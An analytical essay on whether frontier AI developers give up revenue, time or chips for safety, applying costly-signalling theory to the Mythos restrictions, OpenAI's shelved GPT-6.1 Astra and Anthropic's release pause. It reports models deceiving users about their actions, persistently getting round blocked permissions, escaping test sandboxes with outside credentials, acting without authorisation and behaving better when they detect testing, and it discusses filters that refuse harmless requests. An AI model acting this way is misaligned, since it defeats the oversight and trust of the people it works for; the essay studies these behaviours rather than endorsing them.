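# Whether AI companies accept real costs for safety, and how to tell meaningful governance from symbolic governance

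## What safety competes with inside an AI company

A few companies, known in the field as frontier developers or labs, train the world's most capable AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They sell what they build, and several have also warned that it could do great harm. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told investors in October 2026 that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

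These companies say they will accept some loss of speed, revenue and computing power to keep their models safe. Safety work includes finding out what a model can do, training it to pursue what its developers and users intend (alignment), blocking misuse by customers, and keeping thieves from copying the model. All of this takes resources that the company could otherwise use to improve its product or serve more customers.

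### From pretraining to release

A model goes through roughly five stages, and at each of them someone could say stop.

1. **Pretraining.** The developer feeds a neural network an enormous body of text, code and other data, and adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the network predicts that data well. The company can halt the run, or decline to start it. In 2026 Anthropic put off the pretraining of a new model by more than a month while it improved its defences against theft of the weights, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures*.
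2. **Reinforcement learning.** The model attempts tasks in practice settings called environments (a programming problem with an automatic checker, say), and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. A developer can drop an environment that teaches bad habits or carries risks of its own.
3. **Testing.** Staff, and sometimes outsiders, measure the model's abilities and look for bad behaviour. A worrying result is a reason to send the model back for more training or to add safeguards.
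4. **Internal deployment.** Employees use the model for their own work, which includes building its successor. Anthropic warned investors that flaws could pass from one model to the next this way and would be hard to find, as CBS News reported. Here a stop means limiting who in the company may use the model, and for what.
5. **Release.** The company sells access. It can also sell to selected customers only, or block the riskiest abilities for everyone else. Anthropic told investors that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

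In practice the stages overlap. Testing goes on throughout, and employees may be using a model while colleagues are still training it. The stage at which a company stops also matters a great deal. A company that refuses to start pretraining has no new model, whereas one that withholds a finished model loses sales but can still have its researchers use it to build the next one.

### The four costs

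Safety work uses computing power and skilled staff, lowers revenue when a company withholds or weakens a product, and takes time.

Computing power accounted for $7.33 billion of Anthropic's $12.65 billion in operating expenses in 2025, or 58 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). The same chips can train a new model, answer paying customers or run a safety experiment, but they can't do all three at once. In a draft of its prospectus (the document a company gives investors before it first sells shares to the public), Anthropic called safety work "resource-intensive", with unclear returns, and said it had to divide limited funds between computing power, talent and safety, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*.

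Money is less limited for Anthropic than chips that are already running, people who know how to use them, and time. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, points out that the company held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June 2026. Anthropic had also promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing over the coming years, so it can't treat that money as spare. Still, with about $130 billion in hand, it can afford more safety researchers.

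Skilled staff are scarce, and Anthropic lists the loss of key people among the risks to its business, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The company had about 5,300 employees in September 2026 and took in about $6.6 million per employee over the previous twelve months, based on figures that thezvi quoted from the prospectus. Moving one engineer from product work to safety would hardly cost that much a year, since the figure is an average, but it gives some idea of why managers guard their headcount. A reputation for care also helps with hiring. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many recruits had joined because of some responsible practice the company was known for. If he is right, the recruits that safety practices attract partly make up for the staff those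 practices require.

Safety most visibly reduces revenue when a company keeps a whole product off the market, but it also does so in smaller ways. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests will also refuse some harmless ones, and customers notice. Enforcing the rules costs money too. Anthropic estimated that between 5 and 7 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. The quarterly figures in Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* add up to about $33.1 billion for those months, so these customers paid about $1.7 to $2.3 billion. Not all of the violations involved safety, but Anthropic kept earning from these customers while it investigated them, so faster enforcement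 would have reduced its revenue.

### Why time is dear

The leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and a lead can disappear quickly. In 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times, Anthropic overtook OpenAI on the strength of its programming tool, Claude Code. By the third quarter it had slipped. According to thezvi, users disliked several of Anthropic's models and were impressed by OpenAI's new one, Astra, but Anthropic regained the best product "at least for now" with Claude Opus 5.5, released in September. This is one commentator's judgement, but if it is roughly right, the lead changed hands more than once in about a year, and a delay of two or three months is enough for a company to lose it.

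Falling behind matters because customers come for the newest models. Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that it has to keep releasing more capable models to attract customers and increase revenue, The Indian Express reported. Most of those customers can also leave quickly. In the first half of 2026, 83 per cent of Anthropic's revenue came from customers who pay by use rather than by subscription, according to The Irish Times' *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (2026). Its computing bill is much less flexible, because it owes at least $114.5 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft over the coming years, largely regardless of how much capacity it uses.

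As a rough estimate, if revenue grows by a fraction *g* each month and a delay pushes the whole growth curve back by one month, the company loses a fraction *g*/(1 + *g*) of each later month's revenue. Henry Blodget, an analyst whose figures The Irish Times cited, put Anthropic's monthly growth at 88 per cent in February 2026 and 4 per cent in September. At February's rate, a one-month delay would cost 47 per cent of each later month's revenue. At September's rate, it would cost just under 4 per cent, or around $215 million a month based on the third quarter's average monthly revenue of $5.6 billion.

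The true figure could be higher or lower than this. A delay would probably not push back the whole curve, because older models keep selling. But customers who move to a rival in the meantime may not come back. It is also uncertain whether weak models caused the slowdown between February and September. The Irish Times mentioned seasonal demand and doubts about how deeply businesses use AI, and Understanding AI raised the possibility that the market for tools like Claude Code is nearly full. The arithmetic does show that a month's delay can be ruinous at one time and tolerable at another, so outsiders should want to know when a delay happened as well as how long it lasted.

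Delays also set developers back more than they used to. Developers now use their models to build the next ones, so keeping a new model from their own researchers slows down its successor too. Dario Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that progress had sped up sharply since the summer, mainly because of this practice.

Proper testing has also become slower. In a 2024 primer, the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, described ways to test whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. Nobody can responsibly run the ideal experiment, which would give the model to only some novices and compare how many in each group succeeded. A laboratory study with a harmless stand-in is possible but expensive and slow. So the most common test in 2024 was a set of questions that a model could answer quickly. If a model did badly on easy questions, its developer could argue that it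 was far from dangerous. That argument fails once models do well on the easy questions, and then only the slow tests are left.

How much a company gives up for safety depends on what its rivals do. Amodei argued that if developers slowed down together, they could do their safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This implies that a developer that slowed down alone would lose some of that advantage.

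### Who decides, and under what rules

Management makes most of these choices, and the board of directors can replace the chief executive. Some developers have added a safety committee with a say over releases. Shareholders normally elect the board, but under the plan in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its shareholders will have less say than most. A trust whose members have no financial stake will elect the majority of directors, and the founders will hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters.

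Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors have a legal duty to weigh other interests besides profit. Under Delaware law, they must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit written into its charter, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term good of humanity. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value the shares lower because of this duty. The duty gives directors a legal basis for putting safety ahead of profit. However, it does not specify how much weight each should get, so directors who mostly favoured profit could also claim to have fulfilled it.

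Safety frameworks are more specific. A safety framework is a developer's own published policy that ties levels of capability to the safeguards they require. The Carnegie Endowment primer set out the reasoning as an "if-then commitment", meaning that once a model can do X, the developer must have safeguards Y ready or wait until it does.

In the weapons example, the developer first chooses a tripwire, such as the ability to coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. It then tests whether a model is getting close, leaving some margin because the tests are imprecise. If the model reaches the tripwire, the developer must ensure that determined users can't coax the advice out of it and that thieves are very unlikely to get the weights, since anyone who has the weights can undo the model's training to refuse. A developer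 that can't do both should not release the model or even store it.

This commitment was firmer in some 2024 frameworks than in others. OpenAI and Anthropic tied particular levels of danger to particular safeguards or to a pause, while Google DeepMind left safeguards to be decided case by case. Developers have since revised these policies, and Anthropic updated its own as recently as August 2026, according to Eastern Eye's *Anthropic devoted 80 pages of its IPO filing to warning investors*. The promise to wait matters most for judging costs, because a framework without it commits the company only to the safety work that fits its release schedule.

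### The question

In his November essay, Amodei wrote that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. This raises two separate questions. Do AI companies give up anything for safety that they would otherwise have kept? And can any internal or external body make them do so when management doesn't want to?

The words "would otherwise have kept" are important. A company that delays a model because it isn't finished, or because the company has too few chips to serve it, has given up nothing for safety, even if it announces the delay as a safety measure. Amodei claims in the same essay that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. thezvi got nearly the opposite impression from the prospectus, that the company was playing down its willingness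 to accept real costs. These accounts don't strictly conflict, since a public essay and a prospectus for investors call for different emphasis. That difference is a good reason to rely on neither and look at what the company did.

How much a company gives up for a safety measure is also a poor guide to whether the measure works. Months of testing may reveal very little if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves better as a result, a problem Anthropic raised with investors. And some easy measures would have done a lot of good. Hindustan Times reported that in 2026 four Anthropic models got into other organisations' real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises, because an outside testing partner had left internet access on, against instructions. Checking that setting beforehand would have taken almost no effort.

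## What makes a safety measure costly

An AI company's managers know roughly how much weight they give to safety. Customers, regulators and rivals have to judge this from what the company does, because every developer claims to be careful. Economists analyzed this kind of problem in the 1970s, using job applicants as the example.

In Michael Spence's model, an employer can't tell in advance which applicants will be productive. If able people find it easier to get a degree than others do, there may be a level of education that is worth the effort only for the able, and the employer can then infer ability from the degree. This can work even if the course taught nothing, and the political scientist Kai Quek notes in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) that Spence assumed education added nothing to productivity. Spence shared the 2001 Nobel prize in economics, and the Royal Swedish Academy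 of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001) credited him with showing that people may have reason to take visible, costly actions that credibly reveal what only they know.

A costly signal from an AI company is an action that shows the company's intent because a company without that intent would find it too expensive. The action must be more expensive for a company that lacks the intent than for one that has it, so high expense alone is not enough.

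### The separating condition

Let *B* be what a company gains when outsiders believe it is careful. Let the net cost of a safety measure be everything the company loses by taking it, minus whatever the company gets out of it apart from *B*. Outsiders can use the measure to tell careful companies from careless ones only if

net cost to the careful company < *B* < net cost to the careless company.

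Economists call this outcome a separating equilibrium. In a pooling equilibrium, the measure is worth taking for both companies or for neither, so they behave alike and outsiders learn nothing from the choice.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Two developers each consider delaying a model by two months for extra testing. The delay would lose each of them $300 million in sales but earn a reputation for care worth $200 million in customers, recruits and goodwill from regulators. The careful developer's managers worry about the harm their model might do to other people, and they would pay $180 million for the reduction in risk that the tests would bring. Their net cost before counting reputation is $120 million, which is less than the reputation is worth, so they delay. The careless developer's managers worry only about lawsuits, and they value the same reduction in risk at $20 million.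 Their net cost is $280 million, which is more than the reputation is worth, so they release on time.

If the value of the reputation rose to $300 million, as it might shortly before a company goes public, the careless developer would come out $20 million ahead by delaying. It would then delay too, and the delay would no longer distinguish the two developers. A measure that costs only $50 million in sales also fails to distinguish them, because both would take it. Outsiders don't know these figures for real companies, but they can still ask whether a company indifferent to safety would have done the same thing.

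*The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) formalizes the condition. A sender shows work of quality *q*, and a low-ability sender gains Δ if others mistake it for a high-ability one. The lowest quality that separates the two is the one at which imitation costs the low-ability sender exactly what it would gain, or *C*ₗ(*q*) = Δ. A high-ability sender can produce the same quality at a lower cost. The paper finds that letting senders use AI to produce the work can change the cost of imitation so much that both types send the same signal. If this holds for safety reports, a long, polished report is weaker evidence of effort than it was a few years ago.

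Plain promises are even weaker signals. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) deals with AI agents that advertise their abilities to one another. When claims are free and unchecked, unreliable agents copy the claims of reliable ones, and agents gain nothing by becoming more reliable. The remedy is to impose a cost that honest agents will accept and agents that exaggerate will not, but this may be impossible where nobody can devise a convincing test. A signal that works at first may also stop working. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) lists among the open problems how easily a developer can fake a signal and how the signal's meaning shifts once developers have an incentive to send it.

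### Four ways to attach a cost

Costs differ in when a company pays them and in whether its later conduct changes the bill. In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner of CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, followed Quek in distinguishing four mechanisms:

- Tying hands: the company pays later, and only if it breaks its word. A public commitment to test and evaluate AI models is one example, because a developer that skips the tests afterwards damages its reputation.
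- Sunk costs: the company pays at once and can't get the money back, whatever it does next. Large investments in facilities for testing AI belong here.
- Installment costs: the company keeps paying in the future, again whatever it does. It might maintain tools that account for how it uses the AI chips in its data centres.
- Reducible costs: the company pays at once but can earn some of it back through its later conduct. CSET's example is investment in more interpretable models, meaning models whose inner workings people can understand. A developer might recover that expense by finding faults more easily.

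Tying-hands and reducible costs are higher for a company that means to break its word than for one that means to keep it, as the separating condition requires. Sunk and installment costs are the same for both companies, so the difference between them must come from another source.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers a United States that wants to assure other countries that it would never use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A government that secretly intends to do so gains more from being believed than an honest one, because it can wait until it has the advantage. It would therefore accept any sunk cost that an honest government would accept, and other countries could not use that cost to tell the two apart. Similarly, a developer that plans to cut corners may have the most to gain if regulators trust it and leave it alone, in which case *B* is larger for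 the careless company than for the careful one.

Patell and Guest also point out that intentions change, because new people take charge and the same people may want different things once the gains are within reach. A chief executive's restraint today is weak evidence about what a successor will do. Penalties that look severe now may also seem trivial compared with later gains. They think reducible costs are among the more promising options, and suggest that a government could place assets in escrow and forfeit them if it broke its commitment. A developer could do the same with cash. The deposit would have to exceed whatever the company could gain by breaking its promise, which for a frontier developer might be very large.

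There is some experimental evidence on how people respond to the four mechanisms. In December 2017 Quek recruited 1,707 American adults online and had them read about a Country X that threatened war over a piece of territory. The cost attached to the threat varied at random between 0 (costless), 2 and 10 (extremely costly). Participants then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6. Their average ratings were:

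| Type of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

The table is better read along the rows than down the columns, because the wording differed between mechanisms and affected the ratings even when the cost was zero. In the first three rows, a low cost was no more convincing than no cost. A high cost made the threat clearly more convincing for sunk costs and somewhat more convincing for tied hands, but the increase over no cost for installment costs could be due to chance. Only reducible costs made the threat more believable at both the low and high levels. The participants were members of the public judging a threat of war, so the results may not apply to regulators judging a promise of restraint. But they suggest that a small sacrifice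 may do nothing for a company's credibility.

### Anthropic's first delay

CSET applied the scheme to Anthropic's decision to delay releasing Claude. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Anthropic already had its own chatbot, the first Claude, but did not release it publicly until March 2023. By waiting, it gave up early revenue and probably much of the publicity and investment that ChatGPT attracted.

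"Decoding Intentions" interprets the delay as a sign that Anthropic wanted to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT appeared to set off. It classes the lost revenue as an installment cost. In the paper's view, Anthropic was not trying to win the money back later through a larger market share, and wanted to promote norms of responsible release across the industry. The paper rates the delay as more convincing than the system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) that OpenAI published with GPT-4. That comparison caused a quarrel between Helen Toner, who co-wrote the paper while on OpenAI's board, and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman.

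Other explanations fit too. Claude may not have been ready for the public. Anthropic was a small company and may have lacked the chips or staff to serve millions of users. It may have been content to let someone else find out how the press and public would react to a chatbot. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* cautions that not all signals are intentional and that companies may think about costs differently than governments do.

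The loss Anthropic expected also matters. Before ChatGPT, nobody had shown that a general-purpose chatbot could win a mass audience. The delay looks very expensive in hindsight, but it shows only that Anthropic was willing to accept the loss it foresaw in mid-2022, which may have been modest.

After November the loss was obvious, and Anthropic still waited more than three months. But OpenAI had by then released a comparable product, so more waiting could no longer prevent the rush that CSET says Anthropic wanted to avoid. The cost was therefore clearest in the months when avoiding a rush was the least convincing reason for the delay, and when an unfinished product or a shortage of capacity would explain it just as well. The earlier months of waiting may also have achieved little, because some commentators suspect, without proof, that people at OpenAI had heard about Claude and hurried in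 response.

The delay is still some evidence of restraint, since a company determined to win the market would have been tempted to launch first. But it is weaker evidence than CSET took it to be, because CSET's reading depends on knowing both Anthropic's motive and how much it expected to lose.

### Counterfactual cost

The counterfactual cost of a safety measure is what a company gives up by taking it, compared with what the company would have done on commercial grounds alone, with the same chips, product and legal duties. The comparison excludes the company's own concern for safety because a careful company would otherwise have taken the measure anyway, and nothing it did could count as a cost. For the developers in the invented example, the counterfactual cost of the delay is $300 million.

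A chip shortage can make a safety delay look like a bigger sacrifice than it is. Suppose a developer finishes a model in March, lacks the chips to serve it until June, and releases it in August, citing safety throughout. The shortage accounts for three months of that delay and safety for two. Outsiders rarely learn when the developer had enough chips. In April 2026, about a week after Anthropic withheld a model called Claude Mythos Preview, Fortune (2026) reported that users were angry about what they saw as a decline in Claude's performance, under a headline that mentioned a "compute crunch". In early March, Anthropic had lowered the default amount of effort its programming tool put into a task. A company short of chips might well do that, but it isn't evidence that a shortage influenced the decision to withhold Mythos. Better evidence of whether a shortage caused a delay would be the company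 launching other products that need many chips during the delay, or ending it as soon as new chips arrived.

Publicity is harder to account for, because a company that announces its model is too good at hacking for general release is also advertising the model. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts that Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Mythos Preview while offering the model only to selected partners. Suppose that in the invented example this advertising is worth $150 million to either developer. The careless developer's net cost falls from $280 million to $130 million, which is less than the $200 million it gains from a reputation for care, so it delays as well. The careful developer now gains $30 million from the delay even if nobody gives it credit for being careful. Publicity therefore makes good faith much harder to recognise, but it doesn't prove bad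 faith, contrary to what critics who call such restraint self-serving sometimes suggest.

A company that complies with an enforced legal requirement gives up nothing it could have kept, so only what it does beyond the requirement counts as a cost it chose to accept. The requirement may still improve safety more than any voluntary measure, because it also binds companies that don't care about safety.

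Requests from governments fall in between. On 2 June 2026, a US executive order called on developers to voluntarily submit their models for 30 days of safety testing before general release, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The period had reportedly been 90 days before companies lobbied against it.

A developer that submits a model for those 30 days gives something up only if it could have safely refused, and it may not know whether it could. CFR, a US foreign-policy think tank, described how the White House abruptly changed course and restricted Anthropic's models. The reported reasons were that unauthorised people had reached some limited-access models and that users could sometimes bypass the guardrails on public ones. Because the government imposed these restrictions, any sales Anthropic lost to them are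 not evidence that it would give up sales voluntarily.

The last hard case is a measure that costs a lot and reduces no risk. Suppose the two months of tests can't detect anything, and both developers know it. The delay then has no safety value to the careful developer, so its net cost rises to $300 million, the same as for the careless developer. Both will delay if a reputation for care is worth more than that, and neither will if it is worth less. The careful developer never delays alone, so the delay can't show which developer is careful. Spence's useless degree could still separate people because able applicants needed less effort to earn it, but the lost sales cost both developers the same. If a company wrongly believes its tests work, however, its delay does reveal good intentions, although the public is no safer.

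### Why rivals distrust warnings

A developer gives up less by holding back if its rivals do the same, and it might persuade them to by warning that a model is dangerous. But the rivals have reason to suspect exaggeration, because the developer gains an advantage if it can frighten them into slowing down.

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race* analyses two labs that each have a private system for detecting danger. Each lab decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. Because the labs fear falling behind in the race, they set too high a risk threshold for acting, and even compelling warnings fail to produce joint action. A lab that discloses evidence selectively to make the danger look worse can also undermine trust in the evidence it shares. Warnings are most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence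 itself.

Holding back alone may not achieve much either. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs that each gain by arriving early but bear only part of the danger their speed adds. In the model, the period of rapid AI progress lasts 18 months when three labs race, and 69 months when a common rule limits how much they devote to research. If only one lab holds back, the race does not slow down, because every other lab still gains as much as before by speeding up. Gan calls the calibration illustrative, so the contrast between the two durations matters more than the exact figures.

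When rivals are racing, a company's failure to delay is weak evidence that it is careless. If the careful developer in the invented example expects its rivals to carry on regardless, it may think its own delay would remove only a third as much risk, and so value the delay at $60 million instead of $180 million. Its net cost is then $240 million, more than the $200 million its reputation would gain, so it releases on time and outsiders can't distinguish it from the careless developer.

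In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage expects developers to keep cutting corners as long as they can't show one another that they are taking precautions. He thinks this is hard to prove because a general-purpose system has so many possible uses and because the necessary information may expose trade secrets, private data or security measures. It may still be possible, since inspectors already check nuclear weapons facilities for compliance with arms control treaties and chemical factories in ways that protect the owners' intellectual property.

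## Models held back or released in limited form

By the time an AI company has finished a model, it has paid for most of it. Selling access earns the money back, so a company that stops at this point gives up revenue it could have had within weeks. There are four ways to do this, and they differ in what the company loses:

- Cancelling a release: the company never sells the model. It loses all the sales the model would have made, though it can use what it learned to build the next one.
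- Postponing a release: the company sells the model later than it could have. It loses the sales from the waiting period and perhaps part of its lead.
- Restricting a release: the company sells only to customers it has chosen, and loses what everyone else would have paid.
- Removing abilities: the company sells to everyone but blocks the riskiest uses, or trains the model to be worse at them. It loses customers who wanted those uses, and it annoys others by blocking harmless requests by mistake.

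A company can do several of these to the same model, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026 because its security team found that the model could, when instructed, find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser, according to iPress' *Anthropic обмежила доступ до Mythos через кіберризики*, which relays a Bloomberg report. Anthropic gave about 50 partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and JPMorgan Chase, access through a closed programme called Project Glasswing, according to Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* Anthropic hoped companies would find holes in their own software before hackers did.

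At first, the public evidence of danger came mostly from Anthropic and a few partners. The US Treasury and the Federal Reserve reportedly warned major banks about Mythos, but a warning isn't an independent test. People who used the models over the following months provided better corroboration. In November, Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead said his team had worked all year with successive Claude models to harden the Firefox browser, and that each round had left fewer and subtler bugs, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A model that finds bugs for Mozilla can also find them for criminals, so Anthropic's stated reason for the restriction was real.

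*I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's account that Anthropic first had models of this class in February and made them generally available in June, once it had stronger safeguards against hacking. He estimated that Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He was answering a critic, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, with a list of nine decisions that he said had cost the company commercially, so he had a reason to give a high estimate.

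The delay was at most four months. Any developer needs time after training to test a model and prepare to serve it. If that would have taken Anthropic six weeks anyway, safety accounts for about eleven weeks of the four months. In May, Mint's *Anthropic's over-autonomy problem* described the company as racing to get Mythos ready for the market and its chief executive as eager for it to reach the public. Some of that work was presumably on safeguards, and some was ordinary launch preparation.

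A shortage of chips is the main alternative explanation. Mythos was large and expensive to run, and Anthropic was struggling to meet demand for its existing products, as iPress noted. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, expected labs to keep their best models private for several reasons, only one of which was safety.

But a company short of chips can raise the price or start a waiting list instead of refusing the general public. Anthropic picked partners who could use Mythos to defend software that many people depend on, which fits the safety explanation better. However, Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase could also have paid more than almost anyone else, so a high price might have selected much the same partners.

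Restricting access also makes it harder for other developers to copy a model through distillation, which means training their own model on its outputs. US companies worry that Chinese rivals do this to them. Anthropic would have had a commercial reason to protect Mythos from distillation even if the model had been harmless.

Anthropic very probably gave up some revenue and some of its lead. The amount depends on how many chips it could have spared for Mythos that spring, which outsiders don't know. The public benefit is also uncertain. People in a Discord group got into Mythos on the first day, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a post hostile to Amodei's proposals. By October, Anthropic said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software weaknesses. Defenders therefore had about a six-month head start after the April announcement.

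### Selling a model without its riskiest abilities

The general public first got access to a Mythos-class model on 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. By November, Anthropic was selling one underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2 to everyone and as Claude Mythos 5.2 to organisations that had passed its checks for cybersecurity or life-science work.

Fable has filters, called classifiers, that detect risky requests and block tasks such as writing code to exploit a software weakness, and most biology research. Anthropic passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity or Opus 5 for biology, so the customer still gets an answer. Anthropic therefore keeps the customer and probably some of the revenue. Large companies that use Claude Enterprise can also run Mythos 5.2 inside a tool that scans their code for weaknesses, even if they haven't passed the cybersecurity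 checks.

This costs much less than withholding the whole model, and the cost has fallen. Help Net Security reported that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, while Anthropic maintained that the safeguards were just as robust. If Anthropic is right, many of the requests that Fable 5.1 blocked were harmless, and blocking them lost the company some goodwill without making anyone safer. Otherwise, Anthropic loosened its safeguards and won back customers by doing so. The drop in blocked requests is consistent with both explanations, because it doesn't show which requests got through.

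Anthropic's biology filters seem to have a real commercial cost. Constantin reported that Amodei said biologists joke about how strict the filters are and rivals sometimes use them as a selling point against Anthropic. A company indifferent to safety might still block the worst requests, since a customer making a weapon with its help would be a legal and political disaster, but it would have little reason to block most biology research.

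Anthropic also held back some abilities during training. *「Claude Fable 5.2」「Mythos 5.2」発表 性能と速度を向上、API料金は20％引き下げ* (Mynavi News, 2026) reports that it deliberately kept the new model at about the level of Opus 5.5 for certain kinds of research that could directly speed up AI development. Because the model never acquired these abilities, Anthropic can't restore them for its own staff the way it could by switching off a filter, so the limit slows its own researchers as well as its customers. The limit was narrow, and Fable 5.2 still scored 49.1 per cent to Opus 5.5's 45.5 per cent on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether open-source maintainers would accept a model's code. Outsiders can't see how good the model would have been at AI research without the limit, so they have to take the size of the sacrifice on trust.

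OpenAI limited GPT-6 Astra's strongest cyber abilities when it released the model in September 2026. It had reasoned similarly that spring, when it planned to offer a cybersecurity product to selected partners and said defenders should get such tools first. By limiting these abilities, OpenAI gave up whatever customers would have paid for the blocked work, but it also avoided lawsuits and political trouble. The rest of the model remained a strong product, and Anthropic priced Fable 5.2 below GPT-6 Astra, according to Goel's *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities*.

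### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026, but the Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that the company had shelved it. The model could complete harder tasks without human help than earlier models could. But it did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests and showed "higher levels of deception", meaning that it wasn't always honest with users about what it had done, according to PYMNTS' *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026).

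OpenAI delayed a new model over concerns raised by its own researchers, Beaumont reports in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Jain indicated that it was worse than before but didn't say how far below the bar it fell, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI held back a dangerous model or one that narrowly missed its usual standard.

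Jain explained how a better model can also be less safe. A developer wants a model to keep going when it meets an obstacle, because one that gives up easily is not much use for long tasks. But some obstacles are deliberate. If a company has blocked a model's access to a database, a persistent model may look for another way in. Training it to stay within its permissions can make it give up too soon, which Jain called laziness. GPT-6.1 Astra had become more persistent, and OpenAI hadn't found a way to keep that persistence within bounds.

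Press accounts disagree about whether OpenAI cancelled or delayed GPT-6.1 Astra. PYMNTS, relaying the Wall Street Journal, described a cancellation and reported that OpenAI would concentrate on making future models safer. The Associated Press called it a delay, and so did Euronews' *OpenAI postpones release of latest AI model over security concerns* (2026). Both descriptions may be accurate, because OpenAI could abandon this version and sell the same abilities a few months later in a model with a different number, which customers would experience as a delay.

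OpenAI lost less by cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra than the word "cancelled" suggests, because it could still sell GPT-6 Astra and launched a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol, at almost the same time. It gave up the extra money it would have earned with GPT-6.1 Astra. Some customers would have paid more for the better model, and without it, others would have waited or gone to a rival.

Even a company indifferent to safety might not have released GPT-6.1 Astra. Businesses that let an AI agent work unsupervised want to know what it did, so an agent that misreports its actions is a defective product. The timing also put pressure on OpenAI. The week before the announcement, it had paused the training of its most advanced models after disclosing that some of its agents had accessed government websites without authorisation, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement.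 Another incident then would have been very damaging to the company.

Still, companies often sell defective software and fix it later. OpenAI had a launch planned within days or weeks, and its model was better at what customers pay for. It probably gave up revenue, and some of what it gained in return was protection for its own business.

AI companies have no common standard for releasing models. In November Anthropic reported how its models behaved in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain a model. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping it. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for the older Mythos 5. The AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 test runs in late July, 17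 of them by Mythos 5.

These tests show that one company can release a model with a serious tendency to exceed its permissions while another shelves a model partly for that reason. However, they aren't the tests OpenAI used, and the sandbox results don't show what Anthropic knew when it released Mythos 5.

### Anthropic's pause on general release

In an essay on 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models. He said this was because safeguards against misuse weren't yet good enough, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*. He also announced a delay in pretraining the next model, a separate measure with a different purpose.

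Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that Anthropic put off the general release of some frontier models until its systems for detecting and preventing misuse reach a higher standard. The delay is narrower than some headlines implied, because models already on sale remain available and restricted releases, like that of Mythos Preview, are still possible. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* reported that Anthropic had separately postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model.

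The pause has no end date. It ends when Anthropic decides that it has met the higher standard, which Anthropic also defines. Leaving the date open makes sense as a safety policy, because a fixed date would let the company release a model whether or not the safeguards were ready. But because Anthropic sets and judges the standard, outsiders can't tell whether it has broken its word. If it resumes releases in January, it can say that the safeguards have improved, and few people will be able to dispute that.

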